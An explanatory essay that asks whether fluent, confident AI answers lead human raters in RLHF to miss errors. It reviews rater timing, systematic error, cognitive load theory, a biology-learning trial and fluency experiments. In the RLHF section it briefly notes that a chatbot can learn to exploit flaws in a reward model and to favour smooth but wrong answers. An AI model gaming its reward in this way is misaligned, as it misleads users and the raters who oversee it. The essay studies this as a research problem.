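# Fluent AI text and errors in human feedback: does cognitive load explain inflated ratings?

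## How ratings train a model, and what easy text might do to them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model to produce answers that people rate highly. Companies that build chatbots use it, along with other methods, to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions usefully. Raters, who may be paid annotators, experts or volunteer users, read AI answers and record which they prefer. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer, which improves accuracy when raters reward accuracy. But if they miss mistakes in answers that read smoothly and sound confident, and reward those answers anyway, training pushes the model to write that way whether or not it is right.

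The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the faults of preference data, along with labelling noise and a bias towards length. It is less clear why raters would make this mistake, and the remedy depends on the cause. One possible cause, drawn from educational psychology, is cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory. Students in a 2026 learning trial found a text chatbot easy and engaging, yet its use was associated with the lowest test scores, which the researchers attributed to cognitive load. It might affect raters in a similar way.

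### From a choice to a trained model

In an invented example, a user asks which planet is the hottest. Answer A reads, "Mercury is the hottest planet, because it orbits closest to the Sun." Answer B opens with "Probably Venus, though Mercury is nearer the Sun", then explains that a dense carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat on Venus and keeps its surface at around 460 °C, somewhat above Mercury's daytime peak. Answer B is correct, but it is hedged and harder to follow than Answer A, which is short and smooth but wrong.

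In the first step of RLHF, a rater sees responses A and B side by side and picks one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. In its simplest form, it contains only the choice, not the reason, so a vote for A from someone who believes the claim about Mercury looks the same as one from someone who just liked the short sentence.

In the second step, developers use many of these labels to train a separate model, the reward model, to score answers. They adjust it until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the alternatives. It can then score answers that no person has read.

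In the third step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A single mistaken vote for Mercury has almost no effect. But if raters choose answers like A across thousands of questions, the reward model can learn what those answers have in common, and the chatbot will then produce more of it, even on subjects no rater saw. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this stage of training, a reward model is only an approximation, and a chatbot can learn to exploit its flaws during training.

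### What human labels still do in late 2026

RLHF is now one source of reward among several. When a program can check an answer, by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running tests on code, developers can let the program assign the score, though this mostly doesn't work for open-ended helpfulness. *What Broke & Why* recommends it wherever the task allows, because a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run.

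Some developers now use rubrics for open-ended tasks, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that an AI judge assesses each criterion separately, that the results are combined into one score, and that the method depends strongly on how good the judge is. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), treats rubrics as a complement to checkable rewards and reports work in which combining the two beat using either alone. Developers can also use a simpler form of AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparison that a rater would have made.

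People have not dropped out of the process, though. The current laboratory documents are terse about it, but they say enough to establish that much:

- Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes human-preference data in the material for post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on large bodies of text. It also lists reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback" among the safety measures, without defining "critic". Google (2026) still listed human-preference data in a summary of Gemini's training data from July.
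- Anthropic, in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains in its section on training that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason. That section does not mention human preference labels, which is weak evidence either way, since it runs to only three short paragraphs.

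None of these training sections gives figures, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of a current model's behaviour traces back to raters. Human choices can also enter training through rubrics. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, paired a crowd's preferences on contested questions with explicit rubrics so that researchers could inspect why the crowd preferred one answer to another. A bias in the crowd's choices could presumably pass into rubrics that researchers derive from them.

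The labels probably matter most for open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer. On those questions, other signals are also least likely to correct a mistake that raters share.

### Under a minute per judgement

Raters spend little time on each judgement. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, July 2026) logged 4,200 judgements by 32 professional annotators. For each one, an annotator read a conversation of three to five turns and two candidate replies, then marked one reply as more helpful (or, in the other half of the study, more harmless) or chose "neutral". The median judgement took 48.0 seconds for harmlessness and 47.0 seconds for helpfulness, and the means were 56.2 and 57.4 seconds. The annotators later watched a replay of their own work and talked through their reasons, which took about five times as long.

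These figures leave out idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, which may well include time annotators spent away from the screen looking something up, so the true time could be longer. The annotators were also judging helpfulness and harmlessness, with no specific instruction to verify facts. The timings therefore give only a rough sense of scale. Forty-eight seconds is enough to read two short replies, form an impression and perhaps look up which planet is hottest, but not to check ten separate claims in a long answer about tax law.

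### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Quick judgements will contain mistakes, but some kinds do much less harm than others. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking B, the right answer about Venus. A single rater is wrong 40% of the time, but a majority of 101 raters is wrong only about 2% of the time, because their errors mostly cancel out. This is random error, and the remedy is more raters or more comparisons.

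Now suppose that the smoothness of A sways every rater, so that each has only a 40% chance of picking B. By the same arithmetic, the majority of 101 raters picks A about 98% of the time. This is systematic error, and collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Human feedback is also expensive to collect, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses.

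Raters are certainly inconsistent. In an experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons they had made three days earlier, with their original choices hidden. Across 75 comparisons, they favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. That is a lot of inconsistency, but it could all be random, since the figure doesn't show whether the changes lean in one direction.

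In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that rater inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematically biased in one direction. When they filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would tend to leave the means roughly unchanged. The result supports the general claim that rater error can be systematic, but the study covered only judgements of harm, so it leaves open whether such errors favour fluent text.

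Developers may not notice such problems. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators did not detect that their preferences had been swapped. Reward models then learned from the unstable labels with no visible change in the standard evaluation metrics.

### Cognitive load, in two opposite senses

Cognitive load theory, developed by the educational psychologist John Sweller, is an account of why some teaching materials work better than others. It starts from the fact that working memory can hold only a few elements for a short time. Long-term memory has no practical limit, so working memory is the bottleneck for new knowledge. *AI-based Verbal and Visual Scaffolding in a Serious Game* (2026), a study of an educational game, gives the usual three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the subject relative to what the learner already knows. Extraneous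 load is the unnecessary effort that poor presentation causes. Germane load is the effort of building understanding and connecting new material with old.

According to *A Dual-SOM Learner Model of Instructional Efficiency within Cognitive Load Theory* (2026), Sweller and others no longer add germane load to the total as a separate quantity in more recent versions of the theory. They treat it as the learner redirecting working memory from extraneous activity to the subject itself.

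For a rater comparing the two answers about planets, the intrinsic load comes from holding several facts in mind at once: distance from the Sun, thickness of atmosphere, and temperature by day and by night. An astronomer does this with little effort. *Precision Proactivity* (2025), a study of AI-assisted work, makes the general point that experts can treat as one unit what novices must handle as several. A clumsy sentence in B would add extraneous load. Stopping to ask whether nearness to the Sun settles the question would be germane effort, but nothing in A prompts a reader to do so.

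Taken at face value, the theory predicts that raters should catch more errors in easier text, because it carries less extraneous load and leaves more capacity for the substance. To conclude that easy text misleads raters, one has to add the premise that people who find a text easy leave the spare capacity unused. That may well be true, but it concerns what people bother to do, whereas the core of the theory concerns what they can hold in mind. The theory is also about learning, and a rater does not need to learn anything to pick a response.

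The phrase "cognitive load" has come to cover two opposite worries about raters: underload, where the text is so easy that they stop thinking, and overload, where the comparison is so demanding that they take shortcuts. He and colleagues had overload in mind when they limited conversations to five turns to prevent "excessive cognitive load", although they did not measure workload and acknowledge the omission. *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024), a survey, cites the psychologist Fred Paas and colleagues for the view that performance degrades when load is either too low or too high. *Distribution of Cognitive Load in Web Search* had already observed in 2010 that even a single discipline may lack a common definition of the term.

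Underload and overload could both be real, on different tasks. But someone who invokes "load" only after seeing the result can explain any outcome, and so predicts nothing. They can attribute an error on an easy comparison to underload, an error on a hard one to overload, and a correct choice to the right amount of load. To make a testable claim, they have to state in advance which comparisons will produce underload and which overload, and measure load by something other than the errors it is meant to explain. Researchers could then distinguish the two, because making the text harder to read should reduce errors among underloaded raters and increase them among overloaded ones.

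### Five explanations and what each predicts

Five explanations could account for a change in a rater's choice between A and B, and some of them can be true together.

According to the ease explanation, the rater takes the ease of reading A as a sign that A is good or true. This is a testable form of the underload worry. According to the confidence explanation, raters take a sure tone, technical wording or length as a sign of knowledge, even when the text is harder to read, so A's flat assertion would rate higher than B's "probably". Both explanations predict a higher rating for A. Their predictions would differ for a long wrong answer full of jargon, which is tiring to read but sounds expert.

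The checking-effort explanation is that the rater could look up the temperature of Venus, but doing so takes more effort than they can or will spend, so they judge by appearance. Much of the worry about cognitive overload fits this explanation. The ability explanation is that raters miss errors they could not find even with full effort. This is hardly plausible for a question about planets, but it might fully explain missed errors in a long mathematical proof or an answer about drug interactions. The real-quality explanation is that clear presentation is part of what makes an answer good, so rewarding it is not an error. This explains a choice between two correct answers better than it explains a vote for an incorrect one, such as Mercury.

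The table shows what each explanation alone predicts for the wrong answer A. In the first two columns, an experimenter edits A without changing its factual claims.

| Explanation | (a) Reading gets easier | (b) Tone gets surer | (c) Raters get more time | (d) Checking gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | More raters accept A | No change | Little change, since nothing prompts doubt | Little change while checking is optional |
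| Confidence | No change | More raters accept A | Little change, since the tone still reassures | Little change while checking is optional |
| Checking cost | More accept A while checks stay costly | More accept A while checks stay costly | Fewer accept A, if time was what they lacked | Fewer accept A |
| Ability | No change | No change | No change | No change, unless the aid supplies the missing knowledge |
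| Real quality | Raters like A more but do not believe it more | Little change | The liking for clear text remains | The liking for clear text remains; A loses once its error shows |

Testing these predictions requires an experimenter to vary one factor at a time. Shortening an answer's sentences often removes its hedges too, which changes the factors in columns (a) and (b) together. Ordinary chatbot answers constantly mix ease and confidence, so we can't tell which one is responsible just from finding that raters prefer answers like A. The prediction in the checking-cost row of column (a) is also less certain than it looks, because plainer text may make each claim easier to pick out and verify, which would work against A.

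Raters' inability to tell which answer is right does not by itself explain a lean towards smooth text. If they used no other cue, they would choose at random and their errors would cancel out. The ability explanation therefore has to be combined with ease or confidence. Similarly, the effort of checking explains why raters fall back on appearance, but not which feature of the appearance they use. So columns (a) and (b) mainly test what raters go by, and columns (c) and (d) mainly test why they do not look beyond it.

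The real-quality explanation needs a different kind of test, one that asks raters separately which answer is better and which is correct. A rater can sensibly prefer the smoother of two answers while knowing that it contains a mistake. An experimenter who asks only "which is better?" cannot tell that rater from one who was fooled by the smooth wording. If smoothing A's wording makes more people say that Mercury is the hottest planet, they have made an error that a taste for clear writing does not explain.

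## A biology-learning trial: high ratings and the lowest test scores

*Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026) reports a trial in which learners used one of three tools to study meiosis, the type of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, then took a test and gave their opinions of the tool. Those who used a text-only chatbot rated it well but had the lowest average score. The comparisons behind this result support a narrower claim than a direct warning about human feedback.

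### Three tools and one textbook

All three tools drew on the same 447 pages of a biology textbook:

- MuDoC is a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that answers questions with text and with pictures taken from the book.
- TexDoC is the same chatbot without the pictures. Both chatbots link their claims to the passages they came from.
- DocSearch does not chat. It finds up to ten relevant passages or images and highlights them in the book, and the user does the reading.

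The researchers used the online platform Prolific to recruit US adults who had majored in biology, and paid them $20 for about 75 minutes. Of the 162 people who finished, they excluded 17 for failing attention checks, 18 for doing too little in the learning session and 3 for technical problems. The remaining 124 had been randomly assigned to the tools.

Participants first answered ten multiple-choice questions on cell division, and anyone with fewer than four right answers could not continue. The rest watched a 15-minute video on meiosis and a two-minute video on their tool. They then had 15 to 25 minutes to study with the tool, guided by three learning objectives, with a notepad beside it. Afterward, they took a second ten-question test and then the survey.

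| Average per participant | MuDoC | TexDoC | DocSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 42 | 41 | 41 |
| Pre-test score, out of 10 | 6.92 | 6.91 | 6.98 |
| Post-test score, out of 10 | 7.24 | 6.55 | 6.77 |
| Standard deviation of post-test | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| Questions or searches | 7.26 | 8.29 | 5.27 |
| Edits to notes | 7.1 | 7.5 | 11.4 |

### One significant gap in the scores

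Post-test scores differed significantly across the three groups (p = .012). In pairwise comparisons, only the gap between the two chatbots was significant, at 0.69 points (p = .010). If the chatbots taught equally well, a gap that large would occur in about one trial in a hundred. The gap is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, which is a lot for only adding pictures. MuDoC's lead of 0.47 points over DocSearch was not significant (p = .11).

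TexDoC users had the lowest average score, 0.22 points below DocSearch users, but the trial was too small to distinguish that gap from zero. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from about 0.7 points in favour of search to about 0.25 points in favour of text chat, so the trial did not establish that text chat teaches less than search.

TexDoC users also scored lower on the second test than on the first, but the questions were different, so the drop doesn't show that they got worse. The pre-test covered cell division broadly and had three visual questions. The post-test covered the three learning objectives, and seven of its ten questions were visual. MuDoC users saw diagrams inside the answers, while TexDoC users had to open another tab and find them. A mostly visual test will tend to favour the tool that shows pictures. The benefit of putting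 diagrams in answers is a reasonable finding about how to teach biology, but it has little to do with fluent prose. The published scores are totals over all ten questions, so we can't tell whether TexDoC users also did worse on the three questions that needed no picture.

### Similar ratings for both chatbots

Participants rated both chatbots significantly higher than DocSearch on six of the seven survey items: being easy to navigate, engaging, detailed, helpful and clear, and helping them form follow-up questions. On the seventh, whether the tool "makes me think", MuDoC scored significantly higher than DocSearch (p = .010), but TexDoC did not (p = .163). Participants rated the two chatbots similarly.

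The most relevant result for human feedback is that users of one chatbot scored better than users of the other, but the ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots. A developer with only those ratings would have seen no reason to add the pictures, although nine TexDoC users complained about the lack of visual aids when an open question asked about frustrations. With about 41 people per group, however, the survey had a good chance of detecting only fairly large differences, of around 0.6 standard deviations, so users' opinions of the two chatbots may have differed somewhat without the trial showing it.

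The trial also found no pair of tools in which people gave the higher rating to the one that taught them less, although the headline suggests otherwise. Test scores differed between MuDoC and TexDoC, but ratings did not. Ratings differed between TexDoC and DocSearch, but the trial detected no difference in scores. This matters for training because a reward model won't learn a difference in quality that ratings miss, but it would learn to prefer the worse answer if ratings ran against quality.

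Most of these ratings were probably accurate, too. A participant could correctly rate TexDoC as easy to navigate and still score badly on meiosis. The "helpful" rating comes closest to a claim about learning, and it showed one of the weakest differences between the tools (p = .017). None of the seven items measured how much people thought they had learned, so Taneja and colleagues go beyond what they asked participants when they suggest that reduced effort may "inflate perceived understanding".

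### Was it cognitive load?

They explain these results in terms of cognitive load. Conversation lowers extraneous load because the learner no longer has to search repeatedly and piece fragments together, which makes both chatbots pleasant to use. Pictures raise germane load because the learner has to connect the diagram with the words. TexDoC lowers extraneous load without raising germane load, so its users find the task easy and mistake that ease for learning. DocSearch users had more extraneous load, but they looked at images and took more notes, which kept their scores level with those of TexDoC users.

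The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure cognitive load, and they use both overload and underload to explain the TexDoC users' low scores. They suggest that MuDoC users did better because TexDoC users had to read complex text, ask follow-up questions and look for pictures in the book, which they call "cognitively demanding". Elsewhere they attribute the TexDoC users' low scores to reduced effort.

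The limited evidence on effort doesn't support the account either. When participants described their frustrations, seven MuDoC users, five TexDoC users and four DocSearch users mentioned cognitive overload. These numbers are far too small to be conclusive, but if conversation relieves load, DocSearch users should have mentioned overload most often.

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, did measure cognitive load. They gave 91 students at a German university 20 minutes with either ChatGPT or Google to find out whether a fictitious friend should worry about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The students filled in a load questionnaire immediately afterwards, then wrote a recommendation without notes. On seven-point scales, the ChatGPT group reported less extraneous load (3.00 against 3.96), less intrinsic load (3.16 against 4.43) and less germane load (3.14 against 4.79).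 In the reasons they gave, they also mentioned fewer of seven relevant points, on average 1.20 against 1.87 in the Google group. In an exploratory analysis, the difference in germane load statistically accounted for the difference in reasons.

This supports the load account better than anything in the biology trial, though the measure is questionable. On one item of the germane scale, students rate whether it is "difficult to connect the central content". A student might agree because they worked hard at making connections or because they were confused. The three loads were also correlated with one another (0.43 to 0.56). Even extraneous load, which in theory interferes with learning, correlated with better reasons (0.25), although this partly reflects the Google group's higher scores on everything. The three scales may mostly have measured how hard the task felt. Since the study didn't assign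 students to different amounts of germane load, the analysis can't show that germane load caused the better reasons.

Stadler and colleagues did not ask students to rate the tools, so their experiment does not show whether ease improved students' opinion of ChatGPT. They did record each student's verdict on the sunscreen, which is closer to what a rater produces. Of the 44 ChatGPT users, 28 recommended the sunscreen, as did 24 of the 47 Google users, and the distribution of verdicts did not differ significantly between the groups. This suggests that weaker reasons do not necessarily lead to a different verdict. Because the safety question was unsettled, nobody could score the verdicts as right or wrong.

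Lower effort does not reliably come with a measurable loss, either. Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, compared 56 people who answered short essay questions with either a chatbot or a web search. Chatbot users reported less effort (2.2 against 2.8 out of 5). They also scored lower on a surprise memory test (43.3% against 50.6%), but the difference was not significant in this small sample. Within the chatbot group, the 17 people who checked at least one answer on the web remembered more than the 10 who never did (51.2% against 29.8%). They chose whether to check, so more careful people may have both checked and remembered more.

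### Do people prefer the tool that teaches them less?

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) uses the term "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion" for the concern that features that earn an AI tutor high ratings may undermine its teaching. The biology trial did not demonstrate an inversion, though a school experiment in England came closer.

In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026) recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 and analysed results from 344. Each pupil studied two history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Every pupil used a chatbot for one passage. For the other, one group took notes instead and another group did both. All of them sat a test three days later.

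In the group that compared the chatbot with note-taking, pupils did better on the passage they had taken notes on. They averaged 4.89 against 4.00 out of 12 for comprehension, and 10.80 against 8.83 out of 20 for remembering what the passage stated. Yet they rated the chatbot as more enjoyable, less difficult and more helpful for understanding and learning the text, the last by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Asked which activity they preferred, 42% chose the chatbot and 27% chose notes, while the rest had no preference or were unsure. (The abstract turns this into "most students", but it was less than half.)

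The same pupils did both activities and gave the higher rating to the one they learned less from, so this is better evidence of an inversion than the biology trial. Some of the preference is easy to defend, since pupils can reasonably prefer less work than note-taking requires. The helpfulness rating is harder to defend, because it concerns learning and pupils rated the less effective activity as more helpful. However, their average ratings of their own performance were identical for the two activities, so they did not think they had performed better with the chatbot.

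The other group's results count against the idea that ease drives preference. These pupils also found the chatbot alone less difficult than the chatbot with notes, but half of them preferred the combination and only 16% preferred the chatbot alone. Scores were also slightly better with the combination, both for comprehension (4.11 against 3.80) and for retention (9.68 against 8.95). Several pupils mentioned that the notes helped them remember, so at least some of them seem to have noticed the benefit.

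In an older experiment, *Conversational Agents and Learning Outcomes* (Heller and Procter, 2007), 59 psychology students spent 20 minutes learning about the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, either from a web page or from a conversational agent that presented the same content in the first person. Students rated the web page higher for enjoyment and usefulness, and they also learned more from it, as measured by a 35-item exam. A conversational agent in 2007 was presumably clumsy to talk to, so its low ratings are consistent with the ease explanation. The experiment does rule out the idea that a chat format is enough on its own to earn high ratings, or that people always prefer what teaches them least.

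AI use doesn't generally go with worse test scores either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay, with or without access to AI. Students with access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without AI. Some of them had broken the test rules, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies.

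Their students also rated their own knowledge on a scale from 0 to 10. Those with AI gave almost the same ratings as everyone else (0.10 points lower, statistically indistinguishable from no difference), although they had learned more. If they had mistaken ease for knowledge, their ratings should have been higher. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from AI summaries themselves reported shallower knowledge than people who had searched the web. People's sense of what they have learned is a poor guide, but these results don't suggest that easy AI text always inflates it. Ratings that don't reflect a difference in learning look more common than ratings that reverse one.

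### From learners to raters

The biology trial would have to meet several further conditions before its result could tell us about preference labels.

The most basic problem with applying this result to raters is that the trial did not test whether people notice errors. Taneja and colleagues planted no mistakes in the chatbots' answers, which drew on a textbook, and did not ask anyone to look for mistakes. A low score on their test means that someone learned less from answers that were probably mostly right, not that they accepted a wrong one. The result carries over only if whatever held back TexDoC users' learning would also stop a rater from noticing a false claim. Shallow reading could do both. If the cause was missing diagrams, it has no obvious bearing on whether someone notices that a sentence about Mercury is false.

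Learners also have to remember the material and use it later, whereas a rater has both answers on the screen and can forget them afterwards. Raters might therefore check easy text well even if they would remember little of it. But easy text might instead harm checking more than learning, because the learners had a test coming and so had a reason to understand meiosis, while a rater can finish the job without understanding either answer.

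The wording of the question may also matter. Learners in the trial rated qualities such as clarity and engagement, whereas developers may ask raters which answer is more helpful or tell them to put accuracy first. People can judge these qualities separately. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), learners were more satisfied with AI feedback than with an educator's and found it clearer, but a direct test found no significant difference in how correct they thought it was (p = .54). A high rating for clarity therefore doesn't show that the rater believes the content is true. The trial's result would apply to developers' ratings only if clarity also affected how raters answered the developer's question.

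Finally, each learner rated one tool after using it for at least 15 minutes, with nothing to compare it with. Raters usually choose between two answers side by side, which can reveal differences that don't show up in separate ratings. There is a hint of this in an earlier trial by the same team, *Towards a Multimodal Document-grounded Conversational AI System for Education* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2025), in which 30 graduate students used earlier versions of both chatbots and compared them directly. 22 students preferred MuDoC and 4 preferred TexDoC, although their performance on the problems did not differ significantly. The contrast with the later survey is suggestive at best, because everyone used TexDoC first and the earlier MuDoC had extra features besides pictures, including clickable links to the book that TexDoC then lacked.

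Direct comparison might make the problem worse, because an answer's smoothness is more noticeable next to a clumsy one. It might also help, because two answers can contradict each other. A rater who reads that the hottest planet is Mercury, and then that it is Venus, has a reason to doubt one of them.

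## Psychology experiments on ease, belief and effort

The biology trial did not settle whether people believe text more readily because it is easy to read. Psychologists have tested related questions since the 1970s, mostly with single sentences. They use the term "processing fluency" for how easy something feels to take in, whether because of plain wording, clear print or having met the claim before. There is strong evidence that repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it, but much weaker evidence for any other source of ease.

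### Repetition, colour and rhyme

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before, which psychologists call the truth effect. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe the classic 1977 demonstration by Hasher and colleagues. Participants heard forty statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false, and rated how likely each was to be true. In a later session they heard forty statements, twenty of them repeats, and rated the repeats as more likely to be true than the new ones.

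*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled the experiments that followed and measured the effect in two ways. Truth ratings of the same statement rose by about 0.4 standard deviations between the first and second encounters, and repeated statements scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher than new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimates an effect of 0.37 after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, though the effect varied a lot between studies.

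Telling people that a statement is false doesn't reliably remove the effect. In a 1992 experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants learned that everything one speaker said was false. They later judged that speaker's statements true more often than statements they had never heard, presumably because they remembered the content better than who had said it.

For raters, the truth effect probably matters most when a chatbot makes a popular mistake. Many people have heard or assumed that Mercury is the hottest planet, so the claim may feel right however the answer words it. An error about an obscure tax rule is usually new to the rater, so if ease makes the rater more likely to accept it, that ease has to come from the text itself.

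Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read, without repeating any of them. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in colours that were easy to read and others in harder ones such as yellow. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. The difference was about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of the truth effect.

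Even that estimate may be too high. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies that varied the colour contrast of statements. People read the high-contrast statements faster, which suggests they were easier to read, but did not judge them true more often. A meta-analysis that added these results to the published ones found the effect of contrast on truth judgments less robust than psychologists had thought.

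Both studies changed the colour of the letters and left the wording alone, so they isolate ease of reading but are poor models of a well-written answer. Reber and Unkelbach cite a study from 2000 in which people found aphorisms more convincing when they rhymed. Rhyme is a feature of wording, but chatbots seldom use it in their answers. These experiments provide little direct evidence that smooth, ordinary prose makes a false claim more believable.

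### Fluent lecturers and demanding classes

Experiments with lectures use longer material and ask people how much they have learned. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video explaining why calico cats are almost always female. In one version, the lecturer stood upright, made eye contact and spoke fluently. In the other, the same lecturer hunched over notes and spoke haltingly. Students who watched the fluent version expected to remember more but did not remember significantly more.

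Later experiments mostly support this. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors, Confidence in Learning* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues) used a 22-minute lecture and found that students rated the fluent lecturer higher, although their test scores did not consistently differ. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues) found that students with a fluent instructor were more confident in their learning but did not learn more.

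These are some of the best-known results on fluency, but they don't separate the effect of ease from the effect of confidence. A lecturer who hesitates and looks down at notes is harder to follow and also seems less sure of the subject. If students think they learned more from the assured version of the lecture, either difference could be the reason.

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors, with the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less, a reversal not seen in the biology trial. The researchers attribute the reversal partly to the greater mental effort of active learning, which would fit the ease explanation if students take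 effort as a sign that they are learning badly.

Students disliked more than the effort. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, some said in follow-up interviews that the active classes felt "disjointed". They disliked the frequent switches between group work and feedback, and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Some of those are reasonable complaints about how a class is run, so part of the lower rating may reflect real faults in presentation.

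The result also doesn't hold for every group of students. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial from 2024, medical students felt they had learned more in the active session than in the lecture. They also preferred it on the other three survey items, which covered enjoyment, the instructor's effectiveness and whether they wanted all courses taught that way. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better judges of their own learning, though the difference in subject matter could also explain the result. If they are right about experience, expert raters might be less inclined than novices to mistake effort for poor quality.

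### Needlessly long words

Long words can help separate the ease explanation from the confidence explanation, because they make a text harder to read but may make it sound learned. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) tested their effect in several small experiments with Stanford undergraduates.

In one of them, 71 students read an excerpt from an application to graduate school and decided whether to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer had made some excerpts more complex by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest match in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission), the original versions averaged 0.67 and the most complex ones −2.1. Swapping words mechanically can also produce clumsy or inaccurate sentences, so in another experiment Oppenheimer replaced the long words in a sociology abstract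 with shorter ones. Readers rated the author of the simplified version as more intelligent (4.80 against 4.26 out of 7), a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Students also rated the author of a passage from Descartes higher when they read the simpler of two translations.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports the admissions result as significant at the 5% level, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about .09, and the result for the simplified abstract is only just significant. Still, the results point the same way across quite different texts, so needless complexity is unlikely to impress readers like these. In the Descartes experiment, telling students the author's name raised their rating of the author by 1.6 to 1.8 points, about twice as much as the simpler translation did.

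To isolate ease from word choice, Oppenheimer printed the same essay in either a normal or a hard-to-read font. The hard font lowered the author's rating from 4.50 to 4.04, a difference that is significant only on a one-tailed test. The effect reversed when the essay was hard to read because the printer was low on toner. In that experiment, 27 students rated the author 5.0 on average for the faint copy and 4.0 for the clear one. Oppenheimer suggests that readers recognised the cause, tried to allow for it and overcorrected. The sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of the reversal's size, but people apparently don't apply a fixed rule that text is good if it is easy to read.

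These results favour the ease explanation over the confidence explanation, at least for needless complexity. But the students were asked to judge an author's intelligence, not whether the text was true. Oppenheimer also points out that specialists may find jargon easy, and that readers may expect a dissertation to be more complex than an application essay. Readers might also expect a chatbot's technical answer to be complex, so studies need to test directly how crowdworkers respond to complex AI text.

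### Does harder text make people think?

If people read easy text carelessly, making the text harder to read might make them more careful. Adam Alter and colleagues reported this effect in 2007, in an experiment with 40 Princeton students. The students answered three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Students who read the puzzles in a normal font solved 1.90 of the three on average, and those who read them in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45.

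The result was appealing because it suggested that a trivial change to the page could make people reason better. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, for a total of 7,367 participants. The average score was 1.43 with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the hard-to-read font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, which rules out any meaningful benefit on these puzzles.

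Meyer and colleagues also found that the whole original effect came from one puzzle, about machines making widgets, on which the normal-font group had probably done unusually badly. Only 4 of 20 students solved it in the normal font, compared with 16 of 20 in the hard one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the normal-font group had solved it too, the original difference would not have been significant (p = .36).

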